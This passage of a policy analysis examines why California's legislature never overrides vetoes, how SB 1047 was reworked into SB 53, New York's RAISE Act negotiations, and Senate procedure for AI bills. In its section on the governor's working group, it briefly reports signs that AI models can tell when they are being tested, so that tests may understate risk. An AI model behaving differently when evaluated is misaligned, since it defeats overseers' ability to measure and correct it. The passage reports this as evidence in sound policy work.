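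Legislators have attempted overrides since, but none has succeeded. In 1984 the Senate voted to override Governor George Deukmejian's veto of a bond measure for school buildings, but the effort failed in the Assembly. CalMatters was therefore wrong when it wrote in 2024 that the legislature hadn't attempted an override since 1979. Capital Public Radio's *Will California Lawmakers Ever Again Override A Veto?* describes a 2003 vote as the latest, but there was another in January 2012, when Sam Blakeslee, a Republican senator, asked the Senate to override Brown's veto of his bill SB 356. He lost by 13 votes to 22 and had needed 27 to win.

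The closest attempt at an override came in 1994, after Governor Pete Wilson, a Republican, vetoed a bill to deport imprisoned felons who were in the country illegally. Wilson said he agreed with the aim but thought the bill was so badly drafted that it might set criminals free in Tijuana. The legislature had passed it the previous summer with no votes against. The Senate voted 27 to 12 to override, exactly the two-thirds required (the Los Angeles Times' *Wilson's Veto of Deportation Bill Stands as Override Fails*). Minutes later, Assembly Republicans and a few Democrats refused to allow debate on the override.

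All 12 senators who voted to sustain Wilson's veto were Republicans, and only three Republicans voted to override it. So four-fifths of the governor's party in the Senate backed his veto of a bill that none of them had voted against. A vote on passage can therefore greatly overstate support for an override, especially among members of the governor's party. Nearly all of SB 1047's supporters belonged to the governor's party.

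In 2021, the Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* reported 8,710 unchallenged vetoes over four decades, citing the state Senate's research office. *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (Micheli, 2025) gives yearly totals that add 637 vetoes for 2022 to 2025, and Daily Bruin's *Here's what to know about some of Gov. Newsom's final bills* (2026) reports another 120 for this year. That brings the number of unchallenged vetoes to 9,467, or 9,533 if the 2021 figure left out that year's 66 vetoes. Newsom alone vetoed 1,051 bills in eight years, about 13 percent of those he received.

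### Vetoed bills that had two-thirds support

The two-thirds rule does not explain this record, because vetoed bills usually pass with at least two-thirds of the vote. CalMatters' Digital Democracy project checked the roll calls on all 189 bills that Newsom vetoed in 2024 and found that 170 of them, or 90 percent, had passed both chambers with more than two-thirds. The Los Angeles Times found much the same in 2021, when 56 of the 66 vetoed bills had cleared the threshold in both chambers. In those two years, 226 vetoed bills had originally passed with enough votes to override a veto, and the legislature overrode none of the vetoes.

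SB 1047 was one of 19 bills vetoed in 2024 that had not received the two-thirds vote in both chambers that an override requires. About 96 percent of that year's vetoed bills had reached two-thirds in at least one chamber, so roughly 11 of the 19 had reached it in only one. SB 1047 was among those 11 because it fell short only in the Assembly. Judged by its roll calls, it was a weaker candidate for an override than nine in ten of the bills Newsom vetoed that year.

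The legislature has also let vetoes stand on bills with wider support. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed another of Wiener's bills, which would have required licences for pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that handle drug claims between insurers and manufacturers. It had passed the Assembly by 70 to 0 and the Senate by 38 to 2. In 2023, he vetoed a $35 monthly cap on patients' payments for insulin that had passed by 79 to 0 and 39 to 0. Brown, governor again by 2015, vetoed a bill that year to let dying patients use experimental drugs. Only two legislators had opposed it.

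Given these cases, it is very unlikely that six more Assembly votes for SB 1047 would have led to an override. The legislature had not overridden vetoes even of bills with no opposition, and SB 1047 was contested.

### Testing the explanations

For most of the period, the two-thirds rule mattered. When Democrats won two-thirds of both chambers in 2012, they became the first party to hold that many seats in almost eight decades, according to a 2018 Los Angeles Times report. Before then, Democrats usually had a majority, but to override Deukmejian or Wilson they needed Republican votes against a Republican governor, which explains failures like the one in 1994. Since 2012, the rule has usually not been the obstacle, because Democrats have had enough seats to override a veto by themselves for most of that time, including when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

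Now that Democrats have enough votes to override a veto, party loyalty may be what stops them, because the governor is a Democrat too. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley and two other Californian universities, told CalMatters that loyalty and self-protection were the two main reasons. Yet 22 of the 34 overrides in Vassar's table came when the governor's party held both chambers, which suggests that loyalty has not always been an obstacle. Democrats overrode Brown, a fellow Democrat, in 1979, though they needed Republican help to do it. If loyalty prevents overrides today, it must be stronger than it was then, or something must reinforce it.

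Fear of retaliation most likely reinforces the legislature's reluctance to override vetoes. "A governor who's been overridden is generally not a happy governor," Schnur said, and he expected such a governor to veto more bills by the members responsible. In 2024, Newsom received about ten bills for each of the legislature's 120 members and vetoed nearly one in six. If he had answered an override by vetoing a third of a member's bills, that member would have lost nearly two more bills a year in exchange for one override, usually of somebody else's bill. Everyone who wanted the law benefits from an override, but each member who votes for it risks vetoes of their own bills.

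In the one modern test of this fear, Brown became more cautious after lawmakers overrode him in 1979 and 1980. He vetoed fewer bills in 1981 and 1982 than any governor in the state's modern history, and his veto rate fell below 2 percent in 1982. But he was a weak governor by then, distracted by a failed presidential campaign, and lawmakers may have overridden him because they no longer feared him, so his example doesn't show how a strong governor would react. Steve Boilard, a political analyst at Sacramento State, told Capital Public Radio that a less powerful governor might tempt the legislature to try again.

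Newsom's last year in office was a partial test of that idea. He often made demands of the legislature at the end of a session, and *Why a signature Newsom power move flopped in the last days* (Miller, 2026) reports that in 2026 this tactic failed. Lawmakers were evidently less afraid of a governor who was about to leave office. They also disagreed with some of his earlier vetoes strongly enough to pass the same proposals again. *Newsom shot down these proposals. They're back on his desk* (La, 2026) describes how they sent him a bill on data centres' water use that was nearly identical to one he had vetoed in 2025. They had two months at the start of 2026 to override the earlier veto, but instead passed a new bill that he could veto again.

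Retaliation can't be the whole explanation, then, because members who were willing to defy the governor still chose to pass a bill again rather than override the veto. Passing it again takes only a majority of each chamber, and the sponsor can amend the text to meet the governor's objections. The joint rules normally bar a member from introducing two bills with substantially the same effect in one session, but they make an exception if the governor vetoed the earlier one. The new bill still needs the governor's consent, however. In 2025, Newsom vetoed six proposals that he had vetoed before, according to Stocktonia (2025), a news site in Stockton.

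A less flattering explanation is that many legislators don't want the bills they vote for to become law. "They're happy to let the governor be the naysayer," Kousser told CalMatters, since this spares them from voting no. Dayen similarly complained that voters can't tell whether a popular bill is a serious attempt at a law or a performance. This would explain why many bills that pass unanimously die without protest after a veto, and it fits how rarely Democrats vote no. The events of 1994 fit it too, although the Republican senators who changed sides may have been standing by their governor.

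If Kousser is right, the figure of 170 bills is misleading, because some of those bills never had serious support from two-thirds of the legislature. How many did is unknown and can't be determined from roll calls. The problem is probably smaller for SB 1047, since most of its supporters took some political risk by backing a bill with open opposition.

Some lawmakers also see merit in the governor's objections. Micheli analyzed the 2024 veto messages and found that Newsom rejected 30 percent of the bills over their cost, 27 percent over policy, and 22 percent because he thought they were unnecessary or encroached on other agencies' work. Juan Alanis, a Republican Assembly member whose bill on homelessness and youth unemployment passed almost unanimously, told CalMatters that he understood the concern about the budget and would try again. Deferring to the governor on cost is reasonable, since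 he has to balance the budget and individual sponsors don't. But that reason hardly applies to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed over policy.

Term limits may have helped sustain the legislature's habit of not overriding vetoes, but they didn't start it. When voters adopted them in 1990, the legislature had already gone ten years without an override. John Pérez, a former Assembly speaker, blamed term limits, which in his view shifted power from the legislature to the governor. He called the override a "muscle" that can waste away if nobody uses it. Dayen likewise argued that members who expect to move on soon follow their leaders in order to advance. In 2012, voters changed the limits so that members could stay longer in one chamber. The Los Angeles Times wondered in 2018 whether lawmakers who expected to outlast the next governor would be bolder, but they were no bolder under that governor, Newsom.

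The leaders of the two chambers are a more important reason. CalMatters judged that an override would need their involvement, and Dayen wrote that the decision is mostly theirs and that they never choose to override. In the autumn of 2024, the Senate's leader, Mike McGuire, had just stood up to Newsom by initially refusing to convene the Senate for a special session on petrol prices, but both he and the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, declined to say when they would consider an override. Leaders have almost complete control in the autumn of an even-numbered year, when only they or a two-thirds petition can bring members back. They have less control in January, and Blakeslee got his override vote in 2012 despite belonging to the minority party. Leaders can therefore stop an override from succeeding more easily than they can stop members from requesting one, though members rarely do.

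That silence is the strongest evidence that custom helps prevent overrides. Vassar wrote that people in the capitol see an override as "a significant insult to the Governor", largely because it never happens. One more override would cause little offense in a legislature that overrode a few vetoes every year, but in California the first would be a historic rebuke. Its supporters would be easy to identify, so each has good reason to let somebody else go first. Alanis argued that because overrides are so rare, lawmakers might get only a few chances and should save them for big issues such as public safety. But each bill seems less important than some future one, so members can go on saving the option indefinitely.

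Wiener agreed that the obstacle was mostly cultural. A few days after the veto of SB 1047, he told CalMatters that the legislature was a co-equal branch of government and "should be willing to override vetoes from time to time", though not "willy-nilly". He was discussing his bill on pharmacy benefit managers, but he did not ask for an override of that veto either. He said that people in the capitol usually preferred to "work things out ahead of time", as he did, but that nothing was left to work out on this bill. The pharmacists' association that sponsored the bill did call for an override. Its chief executive, Susan Bonilla, a former Assembly member, argued that starting again would waste years of work while patients waited.

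Wiener's preference for settling disagreements before a bill reaches the governor has precedent. Brown told the Los Angeles Times in 2012 that "comity", the respect one branch of government owes another, had made him reluctant to veto bills, and by then he was also skilled at negotiating over them before they reached him. Such negotiation makes vetoes and overrides unnecessary when it succeeds, but it works badly if the governor's office stays out of the discussion until the bill arrives, as Wiener said it did with SB 1047.

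### Other legislatures

Comparing California with other states helps separate the effect of the override rule from that of custom, because both vary between states. In 2021, Republican legislators in Arkansas overrode their own party's governor, Asa Hutchinson, to ban gender-reassignment treatments for minors. Arkansas requires only a majority of each chamber's members for an override, so the votes that pass a bill are enough to override a veto. A governor there can delay a law and argue against it, but isn't a veto player in Tsebelis's sense. In the 15-member chamber example, if 8 votes were enough for an override, the governor at 3 couldn't protect any existing law that the majority wanted to change.

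Hawaii is a closer match for California. It also requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, and Democrats dominate its legislature. In July 2021, they overrode Democratic governor David Ige's veto of a bill that changed how the state funds tourism, which was not a high-stakes issue for the party. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a legislature with the same threshold and the same kind of one-party government can override a veto, so California's practice doesn't follow automatically from its rule.

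Congress also needs two-thirds, and it has overridden 110 of 2,572 presidential vetoes, or 4.3 percent, by Micheli's count. That total includes pocket vetoes, which Congress cannot override, so its success rate against the others is higher. At 4.3 percent, California's legislature would have overridden about 400 vetoes since 1980, but it has overridden none. Party control explains some of this gap, because presidents often face a legislature controlled by the other party and California's governors since 2011 have not. But the gap is probably too large for party control alone to explain.

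Other states set the threshold between these levels. Under the Illinois constitution, as given in 50 Constitutions' *Veto Procedure*, the governor returns a vetoed bill with objections to the chamber where it began, much as in California, but an override takes three-fifths of the members instead of two-thirds. Three-fifths of California's 80 Assembly seats is 48, exactly the number of votes SB 1047 received there, and its 30 Senate votes would have been six more than necessary. With those votes, SB 1047 would have had an override majority in both chambers under the Illinois rule, although members might have voted differently if their votes could have decided an override.

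### The rule and the custom compared

The two-thirds rule and the legislature's custom of not overriding vetoes were each enough to keep the veto of SB 1047 in place. The bill's sponsors were short of two-thirds in the Assembly. If California had required only three-fifths, they would have had the votes, but the custom would still have prevented an override, as it did for 170 other bills in 2024 that had enough votes.

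The custom of not overriding vetoes constrains sponsors more than the two-thirds rule does. A sponsor can meet the two-thirds threshold by finding more support, but no amount of support has produced an override since 1980. The insulin bill passed the Assembly 79 to 0, and its veto still stood. The custom could break, most plausibly if a weakened governor vetoed a popular bill in an odd-numbered year and both legislative leaders wanted the bill. A frontier AI safety bill with rich and well-organised opponents is unlikely to be the first to break it.

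In practice, a California governor is therefore a veto player over almost every bill, including those with more than two-thirds support. In the 15-member example, the gridlock interval under California's constitution runs from 6 to 8, but the legislature behaves as if it ran from 3 to 8. A sponsor who wants to change a law at 5 has to offer something the governor at 3 will sign. If the governor wants no tightening at all, the sponsor has to wait for another governor.

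## Bargaining with a governor: SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Because an override was out of reach, anyone who wanted a frontier AI safety law in California after September 2024 had to write one that Newsom would sign. The sponsors needed to know how much of SB 1047 they would have to give up. Political scientists call this veto bargaining, in which one side writes a proposal that the other can accept or reject but not amend. The standard account is Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), which studies presidents facing a Congress controlled by the other party.

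### What a governor will sign

In the simplest case, everyone knows what the governor wants. Suppose again that laws differ only in strictness, and that the state has no rules on frontier AI, which counts as 0. The legislature's ideal strictness is 8, and the governor's is 3. Having no law is three steps below the governor's ideal, so the governor will sign any bill up to three steps above it, which is 6, and veto anything stricter. The legislature therefore passes a bill at 6, and the governor signs it. In general, if the governor's ideal is p and the status quo is a lower point q, the governor accepts any bill between q and 2p − q.

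A law at 6 is as far from the governor's ideal as no law, so the governor gains nothing by signing. The legislature gets the whole benefit because it writes the bill. Without the veto the law would be at 8, so the veto matters even though the governor never has to use it. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, conclude that one can't infer a veto's power from how often an executive uses it.

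Holding out doesn't help the governor either, as long as both sides' positions are known. Cameron and McCarty describe a proof that the legislature makes the same offer no matter how many times the two sides repeat the exchange, even if one side is more patient. A governor who turns down 6 this year will get 6 again next year, because the legislators know the governor can accept it.

### How uncertainty produces a veto

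In this simple version nobody ever vetoes anything, so it can't explain the veto of SB 1047. Cameron argues that vetoes happen because legislators don't know exactly what the executive will accept. Suppose the sponsors think the governor's ideal could be 3 or 5. A governor at 5 would sign anything up to 10, including the legislature's favourite bill at 8. A governor at 3 would veto that bill but sign one at 6.

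The sponsors can pass 6, which the governor is sure to sign, or pass 8 and risk a veto. Let π be the probability that the governor is at 3. If the sponsors get only one attempt, passing 8 is worth 8(1 − π) on average, which is more than 6 when π is below one quarter. If they estimate π at 20 percent, for example, passing 8 is worth 6.4, so they should take the risk, even though the governor will veto the bill one time in five.

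After that veto, the sponsors know that the governor is at 3, and they come back with 6. The possibility of a second attempt makes passing 8 first more attractive. But a vetoed bill doesn't always return, because its sponsor may leave office or the legislature may move on to something else. If it has an even chance of returning, passing 8 first is worth 8(1 − π) + 3π, which is more than 6 as long as π is below two fifths.

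The governor can take advantage of this. A governor whose ideal bill is at 5 would sign a bill at 8 if it were the last offer, but would much rather have one at 6. If a vetoed bill is more likely than not to come back weaker, this governor does better by vetoing 8 and waiting. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto. Because a veto may be strategic, legislators can't be certain after one that they need to concede anything.

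*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that the problem can be worse when both sides are patient. The veto player's private knowledge can then remove most of the proposer's advantage, because everyone expects a softer offer to follow each refusal. The paper also finds that, under some conditions, the proposer can avoid this by opening with a modest offer that only a reluctant veto player will accept, and keeping the demanding offer for a player who rejected the first in the hope of more. California's sponsors made their offers in the opposite order, starting with the strict bill.

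Governors can also issue warnings, but legislators have reason to discount them because a governor at 5 gains by sounding like one at 3. In a model that Cameron and McCarty take from Matthews (1989), a veto threat reveals only part of what the executive wants but still leads to a larger concession. The threat has to come while the legislature can still amend the bill. Newsom voiced his worries about SB 1047 nearly three weeks after the final vote, too late for the sponsors to amend it.

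### The working group's report

The three experts Newsom named on the day of the veto led a working group that published a draft in March 2025 and its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. The report took no position on any bill. It summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, and that the state protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators and set up a system for reporting harmful incidents after a model's release.

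Newsom had asked for an empirical analysis, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defined evidence broadly to include simulations, technical forecasts and comparisons with past industries such as tobacco. It argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. This partly answered the complaint that a law against AI catastrophes has no track record to support it.

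Bommasani and colleagues also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and even since their March draft. Much of it came from the developers. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The group also cited signs that models can often tell when someone is testing them, which could make tests understate the risk.

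The report was the sponsors' best guide to what the governor would accept, because he had commissioned it and one of its three leaders had publicly opposed SB 1047. It also gave him a way to sign a bill without appearing to reverse himself.

Cameron's model assumes that the executive knows what he wants and legislators don't. The governor may also have been unsure, in which case *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) is a closer match. In its model, neither side initially knows the veto player's ideal policy, and the proposer can produce information about it before making an offer. In California, however, the governor chose the investigators, so the sponsors had to work with whatever the investigators found.

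### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, without waiting for the working group's report, and the Senate passed the bill by 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Amendments in the Assembly later added the duties on developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. When the working group reported in June, the bill had already passed one chamber, and Wiener could fit it to the group's recommendations.

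The final version of SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The main SB 1047 duties that Senator Scott Wiener gave up were the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the requirement to be able to shut a model down, and the yearly outside audits. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from his office, stresses that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

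Some of the concessions came late, after the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill in July. The committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists changes made since then "to address opposition concerns". The sponsors removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

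The governor's office took part in talks on SB 53 before the bill passed. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". A year earlier, he had complained that the office wouldn't engage with him over SB 1047. In Cameron's model, uncertainty makes vetoes possible. The talks reduced that uncertainty, and by the final vote the sponsors had much less reason to fear a veto.

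Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) credited the working group's report with providing "a roadmap" for regulation. He had earlier complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 keeps the computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. This suggests that the complaint was a poor guide to what he would sign, and that covering smaller developers in response would have reduced a bill's chances of being signed.

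### The votes on the two bills

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Votes to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 48–16 | 59–7 | 54 |
| Senate | 30–9 | 29–8 | 27 |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed | |

The Assembly voted 59 to 7 for SB 53, according to the official record, California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025), which names the members on each side. Some documents give the vote as 45 to 7. That figure appears in Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for senators before their final vote, which notes that the roll call was not available. Most likely the Senate's analysts used an early count and 14 members added their aye votes afterwards, as seven members seem to have done on SB 1047.

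The 59 were 55 Democrats and four Republicans. No Democrat voted against the bill, and five had no vote recorded. An election had come between the two votes, so some of the change reflects new members. But nine of the sixteen Democrats who hadn't supported SB 1047 were still in the Assembly, and seven of them voted for SB 53. Those seven included three of the four remaining members who had voted no: Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia. The other two, Jasmeet Bains and Corey Jackson, had no vote recorded.

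Seven more votes would have taken SB 1047 from 48 to 55, one more than an override requires. Those votes existed, but apparently for a weaker bill. A Democrat's no vote is therefore easier to change than it seemed. A member who firmly opposes one text may still vote yes after the sponsor changes it, or after the governor and some of the companies come to support it.

The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) records a 29 to 8 vote for SB 53, with one fewer senator in favor than for SB 1047. The unanimous vote in May overstated support for the final bill because that version lacked the main duties on developers. The Senate vote alone would suggest that Wiener's year of concessions had gained him nothing.

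Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 passed both chambers with enough votes to override a veto. There is little reason to think the margin influenced Newsom, who often vetoed bills with that much support. The concessions that made the bill acceptable to him also made it acceptable to more of the Assembly, so they probably explain both the larger majority and his signature.

### New York's chapter amendments

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, are Democrats, as is Governor Kathy Hochul. The bill required the largest developers to write and publish safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it barred them from releasing unsafe models.

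New York's governor can take much longer to decide on a bill than California's, because New York's time limit starts only when the legislature delivers the bill, often months after passing it. Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

During that time she could ask for changes. New York's governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes a chapter amendment, a second law that revises the first. This gives them an alternative to vetoing a bill or signing it as it stands. A California governor who dislikes part of a bill has no such alternative, and its sponsors have to pass a new bill the following year.

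Hochul used this practice to propose replacing almost the whole act. Her opening offer copied SB 53 nearly word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated it as her best offer, and the legislators refused to weaken their bill that far. The talks stalled for a time before the two sides reached a deal in December.

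| | Passed in June | Hochul's proposal | Agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of which companies are covered | Spending on computing | Revenue | Revenue |
| Release of unsafe models | Prohibited | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, repeat violation | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

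*The penalties come from* DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate**, an analysis by a law firm, and the rest mainly from City & State New York.*

Hochul prevailed on most of the provisions that would have been most expensive for companies. The maximum penalties fell to a tenth of what the legislature had passed. The revenue test leaves out developers that spend heavily on computing but have little revenue, including venture-funded startups and some Chinese companies. The agreed version also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that MultiState found in earlier drafts.

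The legislators won on reporting and enforcement. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours if they reasonably believe it has happened, while SB 53 covers only incidents that definitely have. Their safety plans must describe in detail how they "handle" risks, where Hochul's text said "approach". A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the law and can issue rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Gounardes called the law the strongest in the country. That is a fair claim compared with California's law, except that New York's lacks whistleblower protections, but the final law is much closer to Hochul's first offer than to the bill he had passed.

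Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025, with a memo stating that she did so "on the basis of this agreement". Summaries from that month are confusing because some describe the June text, which she signed, and others describe the text that was to replace it. Legislators introduced the follow-up bill on 6 January 2026.

Governor Hochul took a small risk by signing the RAISE Act on the legislature's promise to amend it. If the legislature had broken that promise, the stricter June text would have remained law. But legislators need her signature on hundreds of other bills, and she would have been unlikely to accept another such promise after being tricked once.

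In New York the governor makes the last offer, so Cameron's model has to be reversed to fit. With current law at 0 on a scale of strictness, the legislature's ideal at 8 and the governor's at 3, a legislature that writes the final text gets 6, because the governor finds 6 no worse than 0. If the governor writes it, she offers her own ideal of 3, and the legislature accepts because it prefers 3 to 0. The law is then half as strict, although neither side's preferences have changed. The December 2025 deal fits this fairly well, since it used the governor's text as its base.

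The model doesn't explain why Hochul had to improve her offer. One likely reason is that a veto would have embarrassed her. Suppose that embarrassment would have been as bad for her as one extra step on the line. She would then have accepted a law as strict as 7 rather than veto it, so the legislators could hold out for more than 3 and expect her to concede something. When she signed, Hochul wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI" and that she did, which would have been hard to say after vetoing the bill.

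### Why the majority didn't threaten an override

Overriding a veto in New York takes two-thirds of the members of each chamber, or 100 of 150 in the Assembly and 42 of 63 in the Senate. The RAISE Act had passed by large majorities, but City & State's account of the negotiations does not mention its sponsors threatening an override.

As in California, part of the explanation is that few Democrats want to rebuke a Democratic governor whose signature they will need again. Opponents had also spent millions of dollars trying to stop or weaken the bill, according to its sponsors, and they would have used the intervening weeks to lobby the least committed members.

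Hochul's offer of a weaker law also made an override harder to organise, as the earlier example of a 15-member chamber illustrates. If the current law is at 0 and the bill is at 8, members 5 to 15 prefer the bill to no law. Those 11 votes are one more than an override requires. Suppose the governor instead offers to sign a law at 4. Member 5 is closer to 4 than to 8, and member 6 is equally far from both. Only the nine members from 7 to 15 still prefer the original bill, one too few to override a veto. All 11 members voted for the bill sincerely, but members 5 and 6 have no reason to override the veto once they can get a moderate law without doing so.

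A majority that looks large enough to override a veto can shrink as soon as the governor proposes a compromise. An outright veto with no alternative would hold the coalition together better, so a governor who wants to avoid an override has good reason to offer a compromise. Similarly, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he also announced a working group, which gave the bill's less committed supporters something to wait for.

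The legislators' leverage was their ability to refuse the chapter amendment. If they had refused, Hochul would have had to choose between signing a bill she thought too strict and vetoing it in public. The sponsors and legislative leaders can make such a refusal credible by themselves, while an override needs two-thirds of the members.

### How well the model fits

In outline, California followed Cameron's model closely. The sponsors passed a strict bill without knowing whether the governor would sign it, he vetoed it, and they returned with a weaker one that he signed. This is the usual pattern after a veto. Cameron found that Congress had made some concession in 80 percent of the vetoed bills it passed again, according to *Cameron*, adambrown.info's notes on the book.

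A rival theory holds that most vetoes have nothing to do with uncertainty. In a "blame game", legislators knowingly pass a popular bill that the president will veto, to make the president look bad. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, Gilmour tested the two theories on vetoes from six Congresses between 1987 and 2000, using newspaper coverage from when Congress passed each bill. Reporters had treated 30 of the vetoes as certain, and the president had clearly threatened another 17. There was real doubt about what the president would do in only 13 cases.

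Gilmour also checked whether such forecasts were reliable. Of 86 important bills that became law, reporters had called none a sure veto, and only one of the bills had passed under a veto threat. This is strong evidence that Congress usually knows when a veto is coming, and it limits how much Cameron's explanation can account for.

SB 1047 was one of the exceptions. When it passed, Newsom hadn't said whether he would sign it, which rules out a blame game by Gilmour's test. Wiener and most of the bill's other supporters were also Democrats, with nothing to gain from embarrassing a Democratic governor. All six Congresses in Gilmour's study faced a president of the other party, as did the Congresses that Cameron's book focuses on. Blame games are probably rarer under one-party government, so Cameron's model may fit California better than the Washington politics he designed it for.

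Cameron's theory explains the size of the concession less well. Cameron expected sponsors of important bills to give up less after a veto, because such bills have powerful backers and are likely to return to the agenda. SB 1047 was important and came back within months, yet Wiener gave up its strictest duties.

One reason is that he was bargaining with the companies as well as the governor. In 2025 Anthropic, which had supported SB 1047 only cautiously, became the first major developer to endorse SB 53, and Meta, which had opposed the earlier bill, called the new law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Trade groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it. Once some leading developers accepted the bill, a governor worried about harming their industry had less reason to veto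 it. In the model a governor's ideal point is fixed, but concessions to third parties can evidently move it.

New information can also change a governor's position. AI models became much more capable between the two bills, and Newsom's own experts reported to him that the evidence of serious risk had grown. He may have wanted a stricter law in 2025 than he did in 2024. We can't tell from his signature alone how much of the gap he closed and how much Wiener did. But the sponsors were still cutting penalties and audits in September, three months after the experts' report, which suggests that their concessions closed more of the gap than he did. If Newsom had moved a long way towards SB 1047, they could have kept more of that bill.

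Wiener also may not have gotten the strictest law he could. In the model, a governor who signs the strictest bill he would accept is indifferent between it and no law, but Newsom promoted SB 53 as a national blueprint. This is weak evidence, because politicians usually praise what they sign, but it fits a bill near his ideal better than one at the limit of what he would accept. If Newsom's office helped write the bill, as Wiener's thanks imply, the legislature gave up some of the advantage of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer in exchange for near certainty about the outcome.

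The model also leaves out how one state's law affects bargaining in another. Newsom had signed SB 53 less than three months before, so Hochul could offer its text instead of working out a compromise of her own. Bores complained that some in the industry wanted to treat California's law as a ceiling, and the deal he accepted went only slightly further than that law. The first state to pass a law can make it easier for the next governor to agree to a similar one, but harder for the next legislature to get much more.

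Both governors also considered federal preemption. Newsom asked the legislature to align SB 53 with any federal standards that matched its protections, and Hochul signed eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The prospect of a federal challenge probably made matching state laws more attractive, since companies complain most about having to follow different rules in different states.

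A first law also changes the bargaining over the next one, because the governor will compare any new bill with that law instead of with no law. The governor at 3, for example, would sign a bill at 6 when there is no law. If the sponsors first settle for a law at 2, the same governor will then sign nothing stricter than 4. If they settle for 3, the governor will sign nothing stricter at all. A modest first law can therefore prevent a stronger one until the governor leaves office or has a change of mind. Sponsors who accept a modest law get some protection at once, which may well be worth it when AI is advancing quickly, but they shouldn't count on getting the rest from the same governor later.

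## Finding 60 votes in the United States Senate

To become law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act each needed only a simple majority in both chambers and the governor's signature. In Congress, even a bill the president supports needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators if opponents filibuster. Neither party has held that many seats since early 2010, so in practice a frontier AI safety bill needs votes from both.

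### From committee to final passage

After a senator introduces a bill, it normally goes to a committee, and many AI bills go to the Commerce Committee. The committee can hold a markup, a meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. The chair decides which bills get a markup. In 2026 the chair was Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz cancelled a markup scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

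A committee chair can delay a bill but isn't quite a veto player, because the Senate can act without the committee. Rule XIV lets a senator place a bill directly on the calendar, the list of business the full Senate may take up, and senators can also offer a bill's text as an amendment to another bill. Committee approval doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law, either. John Thune, the Republican majority leader in 2026, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, got an AI accountability bill through committee in the previous Congress, but it never became law, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

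Once a bill is on the calendar, the Senate needs a motion to proceed to it, which by custom only the majority leader makes. Senators can debate most such motions without limit, so opponents can filibuster before the Senate starts on the bill. To stop them, 16 senators sign a petition for cloture, and the Senate votes on it two working days later. If 60 senators vote yes, at most 30 hours of debate remain, and then a simple majority decides the motion. Opponents can then filibuster the bill itself, so supporters need a second cloture vote and may have to wait another 30 hours. Final passage requires only a simple majority.

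| Stage | Votes needed | Who can stop or delay the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Majority of the committee | The chair, by not scheduling a markup |
| Motion to proceed | 60 to end debate, then a majority | The majority leader, by not making the motion; 41 senators |
| Debate on the bill | 60 to end debate | 41 senators |
| Final passage | Majority of those voting | 50 senators, if the vice president doesn't side with the supporters |
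| Unanimous consent, in place of the other stages | No objection | One senator |

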